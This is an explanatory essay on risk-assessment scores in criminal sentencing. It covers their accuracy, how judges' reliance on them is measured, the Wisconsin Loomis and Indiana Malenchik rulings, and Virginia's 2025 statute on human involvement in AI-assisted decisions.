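# Risk scores as advice in sentencing: explanation and the judge's power to overrule

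## Risk scores at sentencing, and what it means to treat one as advice

A risk assessment instrument is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a risk score, a numerical estimate of the chance of a later event such as rearrest or reconviction. Judges see these scores when they set bail, parole boards see them when they consider release, and in many places judges also see them at sentencing. There a score can influence the choice between prison and a community sentence, the length of the term, and conditions such as electronic tagging. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in the *Online Appendix* to their study of Virginia's courts, list 27 American states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. These practices differ considerably. For example, the Colorado provision they cite concerns only sex offenders, and New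 York encourages the use of an instrument without requiring it.

Under the usual legal rule, a risk score is advice. The judge may consider it or set it aside, but must not let it decide the sentence, which is roughly what the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *Loomis* (2016). It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a given court follows that rule. The answer depends on what the score is, the form in which the judge receives it, and what counts as using it.

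### From the case file to a recommendation

A probation officer or similar court employee usually collects the facts. Criminal history comes from official records, while items such as employment or schooling tend to need an interview. The officer completes the instrument and puts the result in the presentence report, which tells the judge about the convicted person before sentencing, or attaches it as a separate sheet. Kansas has a court rule on assessments by court services officers, and Vermont's Department of Corrections has a directive on presentence reports.

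*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 36 validation studies, records when each assessment took place. Some took place before sentencing, but many others took place when a person started probation or was about to leave prison, so an instrument's published accuracy often comes from people who had already been sentenced. Officers can also score the same person differently. Agreement between assessors mostly ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the review found no estimate for two of the instruments, OASys in Britain and the US federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment.

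The arithmetic is usually simple. On an invented scale, being under 25 adds 4 points, each earlier felony conviction adds 2, and being on probation at the time of the offence adds 3. A 22-year-old with one earlier felony conviction who was on probation scores 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Cut-offs divide the scale into risk bands: 0 to 5 is low, 6 to 10 is moderate, and 11 and above is high. Someone then attaches an action to each band, such as probation instead of jail for the low band and the ordinary guideline sentence for the other two. The 22-year-old is in the moderate band and gets no recommendation of probation, but a 26-year-old with the same record would score 5 and get one.

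Most real instruments are not much more complicated than this. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most instruments in use rely on classical statistics rather than modern machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, an American bail instrument, has nine factors. Its weights appear to come from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each fact is associated with a yes-or-no outcome, and its designers seem to have rounded them to whole numbers so that staff could add them up easily. Outside reconstructions suggest that COMPAS, a commercial instrument whose maker publishes little about how it works, is also close to a weighted sum. The only real-world exception Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify is a system at Pennsylvania's parole board, which uses a random forest (a method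 that averages the predictions of many decision trees).

The data alone can't settle where a cut-off should go. Lowering it catches more people who would reoffend, but also puts more people who wouldn't in the high band. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative for that reason. Virginia's worksheet for larceny, for example, counts age, gender, earlier adult felony convictions, earlier adult incarcerations and whether the person was under legal restraint, such as probation, at the time. According to *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article on the state's experience, the sentencing commission set the cut-off at the level that would divert a quarter of eligible people from prison if judges always followed the recommendation. (Diversion here means a sentence outside jail or prison for someone who would otherwise have gone there, though Virginia's own definition also counts a shorter stay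 in a local jail.) "Low risk" on that worksheet therefore means something like being in the lowest-scoring share of eligible people, with the size of that share set by how many the legislature wanted to divert.

A prediction and a recommendation are separate, and a judge can disagree with either. One judge might accept the 22-year-old's score of 9 as a fair estimate of risk and still think probation is the right sentence. Another might suspect that the officer counted a conviction twice. If the report prints only "moderate risk", the second judge has very little with which to check that suspicion, and neither judge can see that the score was 9 rather than 6.

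### How accurate the scores are

Most studies report accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick at random one person who reoffended and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the reoffender had the higher score:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(S_{\text{reoffender}} > S_{\text{non-reoffender}})$$

with ties counting half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Fazel and colleagues put most weight on 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and did not involve the instrument's developers. The AUC in these studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The table gives their pooled estimates for the instruments with at least two such studies.

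| Instrument | Studies | Pooled AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised (general reoffending) | 6 | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) |
| Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | 2 | 0.62 (0.53–0.70) |
| Post Conviction Risk Assessment (US federal) | 2 | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) |
| Static-99 (sexual reoffending) | 4 | 0.66 (0.60–0.73) |

The figures for bail instruments look similar. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six instruments, with AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73, as reported by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The bail review calls this range "good to excellent", while the sentencing review calls its own, overlapping range "poor to moderate". Much of that disagreement is about wording, since there is no settled scale for what counts as a good AUC, as Fazel and colleagues point out. The number is more useful than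 the label. At an AUC of 0.65, the instrument ranks about 65 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

Even these numbers may somewhat overstate how well the instruments perform. Smaller studies and studies by developers tended to report higher values, and 14 of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias, often because researchers could see new offences only in the state where the person had been living. However, most studies that used data from the presentence stage reported 0.70 or more, though several were small.

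A more sophisticated algorithm apparently would not do much better in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac trained a random forest on everything the state's worksheet used plus much more, including race and a fuller criminal history, and got an AUC of 0.591, compared with 0.579 for the worksheet. They suggest that both are low because the worksheet covers only people convicted of low-level nonviolent offences, who resemble one another, so the easy comparisons that raise an AUC elsewhere are missing.

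An AUC also doesn't measure how often people in the high band go on to reoffend, which is probably what a judge would most like to know. An instrument can rank people decently even when its labels are badly off. Fazel and colleagues give the example of a band that supposedly starts at a 50% risk, when the true rate in it might be 30% or 70%. The match between predicted and observed rates is called calibration, and only two of their 36 studies reported it, both for the Static-99. In one, the instrument predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, with an interval wide enough to include a perfect match.

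None of this shows that judges would predict better without the scores. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) draw on decades of research in many fields to argue that statistical prediction beats unaided judgement. They also argue that a bail instrument should be compared with a judge skimming a file for a few minutes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that direct comparisons in criminal justice give more mixed results. The scores seem to carry a modest amount of real information.

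### Why a prediction cannot settle a sentence

Even a much better instrument would estimate only the risk of reoffending. The sentence also depends on what the person did, how much harm resulted and how far they were to blame. The same fact can support a harsher sentence on one consideration and a lighter one on another.

Youth is the standard example. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, observe that young people reoffend more and that American law commonly treats them as less blameworthy. In the invented scale above, the 22-year-old misses the recommendation of probation because of the 4 points for being under 25, but a judge might regard the same youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Slobogin estimate that age alone explains almost 60% of the variation in the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, more than criminal history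 does. They worry most about the label "high risk", which sounds like a remark about character. A judge who does not know that the score is largely a matter of age may hold it against the defendant, even though nobody is to blame for being young.

Many legal scholars handle the conflict with a theory that Norval Morris named limiting retributivism. As *Assessing Risk* describes it, desert sets an upper limit on the sentence, and a court may consider other factors, including the risk of reoffending, within the range of punishment that is "not undeserved". A risk score can therefore affect where a sentence falls within that range, but it can't change the range itself. The 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, a model statute from the American Law Institute, follows this theory and uses risk to justify leniency. When an instrument identifies someone as unusually low-risk, the court gains discretion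 to impose a community sanction or a shorter term.

A group's reoffending rate is a limited guide to what any one member will do. In research on the Virginia worksheet, 12% of drug offenders in the low-risk group had a new felony conviction within three years of release, against 44% in the higher-risk group. Despite this large difference, 56 of every 100 people in the higher-risk group had no such conviction, and a judge cannot use the worksheet to identify them. A judge's hunch has the same weakness, since it also generalises from earlier defendants, and it has no known error rate. But the judge may know things that the instrument did not record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples, and add that judges also encounter a good deal of noise in the courtroom, such as demeanour and their own fatigue. The case for letting judges overrule a score depends on their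 ability to tell the useful cues from the noise at least some of the time.

### Degrees of binding force

"Advice" covers several arrangements, which differ in what a judge has to do to reject it. In the weakest, the presentence report gives a score or a risk band but recommends no action, and the judge decides whether and how to use it. Iowa's Supreme Court has taken roughly this view, holding that risk assessments provide pertinent information that a sentencing judge may consider. Strictly speaking, the judge then has no recommendation to depart from, and the only question is how much weight the judge gave the score.

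A voluntary recommendation goes a step further by naming an action, which the judge may simply decline, as in Virginia's sentencing courts. A default is stronger because the action takes effect unless the judge gives a reason against it, so refusing takes some effort and leaves a record that others can read. Under a binding rule, the score fixes the outcome and the judge has no power to refuse. *Assessing Risk* reports that American states have made their sentencing instruments advisory, rather than presumptive (a default) or mandatory. Committed supporters do not ask for more than advice, at least for bail. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin write that a bail instrument should never be the sole basis for a decision or replace the judge's own.

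The formal status of a risk score may be a poor guide to the pressure a judge feels to follow it. Albright, an economist who studied bail decisions rather than sentences, finds that recommendations can change decisions by changing decision-makers' incentives, beyond any effect of new information in the prediction. One possible reason is that a judge who releases someone against a recommendation has nobody to share the blame with if a new crime makes the news. If so, a recommendation could influence even a judge who learns nothing from the score, and two rules with similar wording could put quite different pressure on judges.

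### Agreement, reliance and overruling

An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation or changes the risk band, in either direction. The override rate is the share of cases in which this happens. The rate is a bad measure of how much judges depend on the instrument, though a tempting one because courts can count overrides fairly easily.

In an invented example, two judges each receive 100 recommendations and follow 70, so both have an override rate of 30%. Without the instrument, the first judge would have reached the same result in 65 of those 70 cases, so the recommendations changed 5 decisions. The second judge would have reached the same result in only 20, so the recommendations changed 50.

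Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this point into a definition. Let $y^{H}$ be what the person would have decided alone, $y^{AI}$ the recommendation and $a$ the final decision. The reliance level is

$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

that is, how often the person goes with the recommendation in those cases where the two would have differed. Cases of agreement drop out, because they carry no information about who followed whom. Assume that the recommendation never drove either judge away from a result they would have reached alone. The first judge then differed from the instrument in 35 cases and gave way in 5, so $\gamma = 5/35$, or about 14%. The second differed in 80 and gave way in 50, which is about 63%.

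In real courts, $y^{H}$ is hard to obtain. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) discusses measures that compare a person's initial decision with the final one, and a laboratory experimenter can ask for both. A court file ordinarily holds only the final sentence, so researchers who study real courts have to estimate the initial decision, for example by comparing sentences before and after an instrument was introduced, or cases just above and below a cut-off.

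Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard it even where it would help. We can't conclude from the numbers alone that the second invented judge has the former or that the first has the latter. The first judge may be the better predictor and right to defer to the instrument so rarely. Guo and colleagues therefore compare a person's reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and they split the resulting loss in two. Some of it comes from following the instrument too often or too seldom overall. The rest comes from following it in the wrong cases, which a judge can do even when their overall rate is ideal. Training judges to "trust the score more" might reduce the first loss but would not reduce the second.

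Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign so far that actual judges rely too heavily on risk scores. Their evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States and covers only a few instruments.

The number of times judges overrule a risk instrument also does not show whether their sentences were harsher or more lenient than it recommended. Thirty refusals could mean that judges jailed thirty people the instrument recommended for probation, gave probation to thirty people it did not, or did some of each. A programme meant to reduce imprisonment fails in the first case, while in the second it reduces imprisonment by more than intended.

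It is even harder to tell whether overruling improves decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues against grading reliance by outcomes, which here would mean checking who reoffends. It proposes asking instead whether the person deferred to the adviser when the adviser could be expected to do better. The difference matters a lot at these levels of accuracy. If a judge gives probation to everyone in a band with a 44% reconviction rate, more than half of those decisions will look right afterwards, whether or not the judge had a good reason for them.

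Two further problems affect any study of real sentences. Researchers cannot observe whether a person in prison would have reoffended outside it, so they mostly cannot check harsh overrides. And a judge who departs from a recommendation may be pursuing something other than prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested other objectives. A lenient sentence for a young defendant with a high score might reflect a bad forecast or a sound judgement about blame, and reconviction data cannot show which. Bail decisions are easier to study because in some places the law requires judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Overruling the score is then much closer to making a rival prediction, which researchers can test.

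## Wisconsin: the Loomis ruling that a score may inform a sentence but not decide it

The best-known statement that a risk score is only advice comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis wanted a new sentencing hearing because the trial judge had cited his COMPAS scores when sending him to prison. The justices upheld his sentence but limited how Wisconsin judges may use such scores. Nobody dissented, though two justices wrote separately to say what they thought the rule should mean.

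### The score in Loomis's file

In February 2013 someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed Loomis was the driver and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and illegal possession of a firearm. Loomis said he drove the car only after the shooting. Under a plea agreement he admitted two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them at sentencing.

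The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a presentence report, which came with a COMPAS assessment attached. A bar chart in the assessment showed Loomis's risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten, and all three scores were high. The report said the scores were for choosing people for treatment programmes and deciding which of their problems supervision should address. It warned that they were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence", or whether the person went to prison.

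The prosecutor nevertheless told Horne that the high scores were factors in choosing the right sentence. Horne seems to have agreed, telling Loomis that he was "identified, through the COMPAS assessment, as an individual who is at high risk". He then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision, and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, within a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

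Horne used the score this way despite the printed warning in front of him, partly because his training had taught him to. *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, by Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), quotes him as saying later that judges "consistently get training to make decisions about prison incarceration versus community supervision" with COMPAS. In this case, he apparently gave the training more weight than the warning.

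### The objections under due process

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away a person's liberty. He objected that he could not check the secret method, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took account of his sex.

To challenge the secrecy of COMPAS, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a presentence report that the defence had not fully seen. A Wisconsin appeal court later applied the same reasoning to lesser penalties. Loomis said that his position was similar because COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret and he could see only the result. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the majority, found the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same document.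 It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve earlier arrests. He could check those answers and argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.

Checking the answers behind a score would protect a defendant against a clerical error, but it does much less for someone whose answers are all correct and who thinks the instrument gives one of them too much weight. David Thompson, a psychologist who testified for Loomis, pointed out that the judge did not know which state's population COMPAS had compared Loomis with. Published research did not settle whether COMPAS was reliable. A 2007 report for California's prison department could not recommend it for use on individuals. A second California study, in 2010, called it reliable, although the violence scale, unlike the general reoffending scale, fell short of the conventional standard of 0.70. Wisconsin had not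 yet completed a study of its own. The justices described this research but said they were in no position to judge its reliability.

The complaint about group data mattered most for the eventual rule. Wisconsin requires an individualised sentence, and everyone agreed that COMPAS compares a person with a group. Corrections staff had noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even without having committed a violent offence. Bradley's answer depended on the judge's power to overrule the score. She wrote that a sentence would be open to challenge if the score were the determinative factor, but that a judge who weighs it with everything else still produces an individual sentence. She noted that the Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with the instrument in about 10% of cases, and said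 that the court expected judges to use discretion as well. She gave no evidence of how often judges disagree with it, so the constitutional argument rests on an assumption about their behaviour.

The court rejected Loomis's argument about sex on two grounds. Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often than women on average, but they disagreed about whether COMPAS used sex as a risk factor or only to choose the comparison group. The majority held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants too, and that Loomis had not proved Judge Horne relied on sex in sentencing him. The second ground sets a fairly demanding standard, because if sex affected the score and the score affected the sentence, then sex affected the sentence even if the judge never thought about it. Loomis did not bring a separate equal protection claim, so the court did not decide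 whether the practice would survive one.

### What the court allowed and what it ruled out

Under the ruling, a judge may treat a COMPAS score as one relevant factor when

- diverting a low-risk person who would otherwise go to prison,
- assessing whether community supervision would be safe and effective, and
- setting the terms of probation or supervision, and responding to violations of them.

A judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The court took both limits from the warning already in Loomis's presentence report. It added that a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether community supervision would be safe and effective.

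The permitted uses are hard to separate from the forbidden ones. Diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether they go to prison. For someone like Loomis, deciding that supervision in the community would be unsafe nearly amounts to deciding on prison. One way to reconcile the two lists is to read "determine" as "settle alone", so that a score may count towards prison as long as other factors do too. But that reading would also let a score count towards a longer sentence, which the majority apparently did not want. It called risk assessment "a poor fit" for deciding length and severity, because risk is irrelevant to deterrence and to how much blame a person deserves. It also quoted with approval a principle from the National Center for State Courts, a court research organisation, that a score should be neither an aggravating nor a mitigating factor in severity. The majority never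 quite explained how a judge should rule out probation partly because of a high score without treating the score as aggravating.

The court imposed two duties along with these limits. The judge must explain which factors, apart from the score, independently support the sentence. And any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must carry a written advisement that lists the limits and gives five cautions:

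- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify a high-risk group but cannot pick out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as higher-risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and any such instrument needs regular checking as populations change.
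- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments to use in treatment, supervision and parole decisions, and did not develop it for sentencing.

The court wanted officials to keep this list up to date. For example, once a Wisconsin study was complete, they could remove the fourth caution or report the study's results.

Horne had not seen the five cautions when he sentenced Loomis in 2013, because the court had not yet written them. The justices still affirmed the sentence. They reasoned that he had known the two limits printed in the report, and that the cautions were meant to stop judges from giving scores too much weight, which he had not done. They based that last point mainly on what he said at the January 2015 hearing on Loomis's motion, about seventeen months after the sentencing. He said he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his own findings and would have passed exactly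 the same sentence without it. Loomis's lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. That concession made the case fairly easy to decide, but it makes *Loomis* a poor test of the rule the court announced.

### Considering a score and relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but was concerned that the majority opinion sometimes used "rely" and "consider" interchangeably. The Court of Appeals had asked whether judges may "rely" on COMPAS, and the majority had answered that they may "consider" it. Using dictionary definitions, Roggensack took relying to mean being dependent on something or placing full confidence in it, and considering to mean observing, contemplating or weighing it. In her view, a judge may consider a COMPAS score, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

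Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it is clear at the extremes. A judge who reads the score and gives it no weight has only considered it, and one who lets it dictate the sentence has relied on it. The cases in between are harder, because a factor that is given weight will sometimes change the outcome. A judge might be unable to choose between probation and two years in prison on the basis of the file alone, then choose prison after seeing a high score. Roggensack allows a judge to weigh the score along with other factors, as this one did, but the sentence also depended on the score, which she forbids. If her rule bars all reliance in this sense, the score must make no difference, and there would be little point in showing it to the judge.

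Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority opinion but wrote in a concurrence that a judge who considers a risk instrument must evaluate, on the record, its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. A judge can meet the majority's requirement by discussing only factors other than the score, whereas Abrahamson also wanted an explanation of how the judge had used the score. She thought this would keep judges informed about the research and give appeal courts something meaningful to review.

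But a judge can only evaluate an instrument they understand, and Abrahamson admitted that the Supreme Court had not understood this one. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party, but the court refused it over her objection and without comment. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A trial judge with a crowded calendar probably could not do the evaluation she proposed if seven justices with full briefing could not find out how the scores worked.

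### Indiana's earlier ruling

The Indiana Supreme Court had taken the same approach six years before Wisconsin, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. His presentence report gave a score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which put him in the "High Risk/Needs" category. A second questionnaire, for substance abuse, indicated a high probability of dependence. The judge mentioned both results twice during the hearing and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

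The Indiana justices held that such instruments "do not replace but may inform a trial court's sentencing determinations". The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used* reported that the decision was unanimous. The justices based their reasoning on the trial judge's broad discretion to tailor a sentence. Indiana law lists aggravating and mitigating circumstances but lets judges consider other matters, and the court had already rejected any attempt to make a sentence follow from an algorithm based on a count of crimes. A score was one more piece of information for the judge to consider. The justices were more optimistic about the instruments than the Wisconsin court would later be, and thought that evidence-based sentencing had "considerable promise" for reducing reoffending.

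In *Malenchik*, Indiana also set a limit, which the Wisconsin court later quoted. Scores are not meant to serve as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or to fix the overall length of a sentence, but a judge may use them in deciding how the person will serve it. The limit also affects defendants with good scores. In *J.S. v. State* (2010), which the Indiana Supreme Court decided the same day, a man convicted of child molesting complained that the trial judge had not counted his relatively low LSI-R score in mitigation, but under *Malenchik* a score is not a mitigating circumstance. Indiana's appeal judges have continued to cite the two cases together on how to treat assessment scores, as in *Morrell v. State*.

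The justices upheld Malenchik's sentence because they thought the judge had used the scores only as a supplement. The judge had also discussed Malenchik's long record, his two earlier petitions for revocation of probation, his dishonesty and his habit of blaming circumstances. One footnote shows how little information an appeal court may have. The court reporter's transcript of a key passage lacked punctuation, so the justices could not tell which of two things the judge had meant. He might have said that the risk of reoffending was "quite high according to" the scores, which would mean he used them as evidence of danger. Or he might have ended a sentence at "quite high" and gone on to say that, according to the scores, there were several things to work on, which would mean he used them to plan treatment. The court affirmed the sentence without deciding which he had meant.

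### Proving that a score decided a sentence

To find out whether the score had mattered too much, both courts looked for other reasons for the sentence. Such reasons can show that a sentence is defensible without the score, but not that the judge would have chosen it without the score.

The judge who was undecided until she saw the high score explains the sentence by truthfully citing the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record and the score. A second judge, who had settled on prison before reaching the COMPAS page, gives the same explanation in the same words. The two transcripts are identical, even though the score decided the sentence in the first case and had no effect in the second.

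The majority in *Loomis* described its test in two ways, and the first judge's sentence would survive only one of them. In one passage, the majority reasoned that the score was not determinative because other independent factors supported its use, and her sentence meets that test. In another, it stressed that Horne would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The first judge would not have, so her sentence should fall under that version. Horne's statement in 2015 satisfied both versions, so the court did not have to choose between them. A later court reviewing a franker judge's sentence would have to choose, and I think the first version is easier to apply, since it needs only a transcript.

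The "independent" factors a judge cites often overlap with the score. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and the questions in Loomis's report covered his arrests while on probation and his returns to custody while on parole. Two of Horne's other reasons for refusing probation were Loomis's history and his record on supervision. Much of the same information therefore counted twice, directly and through the score. Almost anyone with a high score will have a record that seems to support it, so a judge can usually find a second reason to cite.

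Wisconsin already had a stricter test for sentences based on false information. In *State v. Travis* (2013), a judge had wrongly believed that a mandatory minimum sentence applied. According to Rosenberg, the state Supreme Court held that a judge relies on false information by giving it "explicit attention", that the judge's later denial does not settle the question, and that other grounds for the same sentence are irrelevant once the judge has relied on the false information. Rosenberg argued that Horne had plainly given COMPAS explicit attention, and that nobody could now separate the score from the rest of his reasoning. The majority in *Loomis* cited *Travis* on other points but did not discuss this one, presumably because it had decided that a COMPAS score is permissible information when a judge uses it properly. A defendant who challenges a score therefore has to show that it was decisive,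 even though a single explicit use of a false fact can undo a sentence.

This is hard to prove, because Wisconsin requires clear and convincing evidence that a judge relied on an improper factor, and the judge is usually the only witness to their own reasoning. Horne may have been sincere in 2015 and still wrong about what had influenced him in 2013. The rule also gives judges a reason to say less, since admitting that a score was decisive invites an appeal, while adding it to the end of a list of factors is fairly safe. *Loomis* and *Malenchik* both upheld the sentence, so neither gives lower courts an example of a judge who relied too heavily on a score.

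In principle, a judge could provide better evidence of the score's influence by writing down a provisional sentence before opening the risk assessment, then recording any change and the reason for it. Neither court asked for anything like this record, which would let an appeal court compare the provisional and final sentences.

### Whether the warning helps

If appeal courts can't detect when a judge relies too heavily on a score, the advisement is the main safeguard. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis*, argues that it will probably fail. Judges learn from it that they should be sceptical, but not how sceptical to be. They also learn that some studies have "raised questions" about minority defendants, but not which studies or how serious the problem might be. Most judges lack the knowledge to evaluate a risk instrument, and the secrecy of COMPAS would stop them even if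 they had it. The comment adds that official endorsements of risk assessment push judges to rely on scores, as does anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later judgements towards it even when it is weak evidence.

The first of these points seems right, and the problem is more than missing detail. A judge who reads the advisement and then sees a score of 8 still doesn't know whether to treat it as a 7, a 5 or an 8. The advisement is the same for every defendant, so it can lower her trust in all scores but can't help her tell a wrong 8 from a right one. Adding statistics wouldn't necessarily fix this. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, repeats the news organisation ProPublica's finding that COMPAS had wrongly labelled 44.9% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. But even a judge who accepts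 both figures cannot work out from them how likely a black defendant with a score of 8 is to reoffend. For that she would need the reoffending rate among black defendants with that score.

The argument from pressure is weaker. The comment cites general research suggesting that people seldom defy algorithms, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's later review found no sign that real judges rely too heavily on risk scores. Still, Horne's case shows that a judge can read a warning and cite the score for the forbidden purpose anyway. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, predicted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a person with a high score will be much less likely to avoid prison, whatever the court has told judges.

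The critics want stronger remedies than the court's cautions. The Harvard comment suggests excluding instruments with secret methods, or restricting their use until more studies exist. Freeman calls for a moratorium on using COMPAS at sentencing and dismisses the cautions as "warning labels".

Several arguments support the ruling, however. Judges predicted reoffending long before COMPAS existed, often from intuition, and excluding the score would leave them doing so with less information. Appeal courts also can't measure how much weight a judge gave to a defendant's apparent lack of remorse, yet nobody concludes that judges must ignore remorse. Requiring judges to name independent reasons may also do some good, even if appeal courts can never enforce the requirement well, because judges will have to look for those reasons and will sometimes find that they are weak.

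These points are a better defense of letting judges see the scores than of the "not determinative" test, which an appeal court mostly can't enforce. But the justices were deciding only the minimum that due process requires, and a legislature can require more.

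## Virginia's 2025 statute and the European Union's AI Act: what legislation requires of the human decision-maker

Virginia's legislature passed a statute on algorithms in criminal justice in 2025. An early draft would have made officials record why they accepted or rejected each recommendation, but the final text requires only that a human be involved. A judge who imposes a recommended sentence without reading anything about its basis probably complies. The European Union's AI Act is more detailed, but its duties fall mostly on the organisations that build and use an instrument, and the duties most relevant here do not apply until December 2027.

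### The Virginia statute clause by clause

Section 19.2-11.14 of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), has two short paragraphs. The first defines an "artificial intelligence-based tool" as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. The definition includes machine learning models as an example but doesn't depend on how sophisticated the tool is. A scale that adds up points for age and earlier convictions is an algorithm, so the definition seems to cover Virginia's sentencing worksheet. The main doubt is whether "machine-based" also limits "algorithm". If it does, a form that an officer adds up by hand might fall outside the statute.

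The second paragraph covers almost every stage of a criminal case, from pretrial detention and prosecution through sentencing to probation, parole and rehabilitation. It requires that the judicial officer or other person charged with a decision make that decision. This changes little at sentencing, where a judge already had to impose the sentence. It could matter more for routine decisions that officials make out of public view, such as how closely to supervise someone on probation, which an agency might be tempted to leave to software.

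The same paragraph bars any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". It doesn't define involvement or require the person to read the score, understand it or record anything about it.

Finally, the use of a recommendation or prediction is "subject to any challenge or objection permitted by law". These words preserve objections that other rules already allow and don't appear to create new ones. A defendant who wants to know how many points he received for being young must find a right to that information in other law. The section also specifies no consequence for violating it.

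### How the bill changed between January and April 2025

Suppose a judge with a long list of cases sees the line "prison recommended" and imposes prison without reading the score behind the recommendation or the rest of the file. Whether she has broken the law depends on which version of the bill applies.

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), as Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced it in January, defined human oversight as a process in which a qualified human decision-maker reviews and approves a tool's output before anyone uses it. The record had to include the recommendation and the rationale for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. The judge would not have met these requirements, because she reviewed nothing and wrote no rationale. This version still had gaps. The "qualified human decision maker" did not have to be the judge, so a probation officer's approval might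 have been enough, and a stock phrase might have passed as a rationale. But it would have left an appeal court with some record of how the recommendation was treated, which the court in *Loomis* mostly lacked.

A House committee removed the documentation duty within days. Its substitute for *House Bill No. 1642*, dated 17 January, barred using a tool as the "sole basis" for a decision and required a human to make the final one, but its list of covered decisions left out sentencing. Unless a court read "adjudication" to include sentencing, the substitute would not have restricted the judge in the example.

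The Senate's substitute of 12 February restored sentencing to the bill and barred any decision made "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation or prediction. Both chambers passed that wording in the enrolled bill. It would forbid a sentence if the judge considered only the recommendation, but a sentencing judge knows at least what the offence was and has usually heard from the lawyers. If she mentioned the seriousness of the crime, she would have a second basis for the sentence, and an appeal court would have the same trouble as in *Loomis* in showing that seriousness played no real part.

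Governor Glenn Youngkin then returned the bill with amendments, which the legislature accepted on 2 April. The enacted text, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), replaced the ban on sole reliance with a requirement of human involvement. The judge now complies because she is human and imposed the sentence. The statute also requires her to "make" the decision, but a defence lawyer would have only a weak argument that she did not really do so, because the legislature had just agreed to remove the wording that would have supported it. The enacted wording clearly forbids only a sentence that a computer issues with no person involved.

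Legislators may not have seen how much this changed. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), a staff summary written for the vote, called the new wording "clarifying language regarding a human decision-maker". The National Court Reporters Association had lobbied on the bill, and an article in its magazine, The JCR, *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), welcomed it as a mandate for human oversight, a term that the enacted text does not contain. Pope's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* reported that Hayes himself had said he wanted to prevent over-reliance on these tools, but the enacted text lets a judge rely on a tool completely as long as she is the one who pronounces the result.

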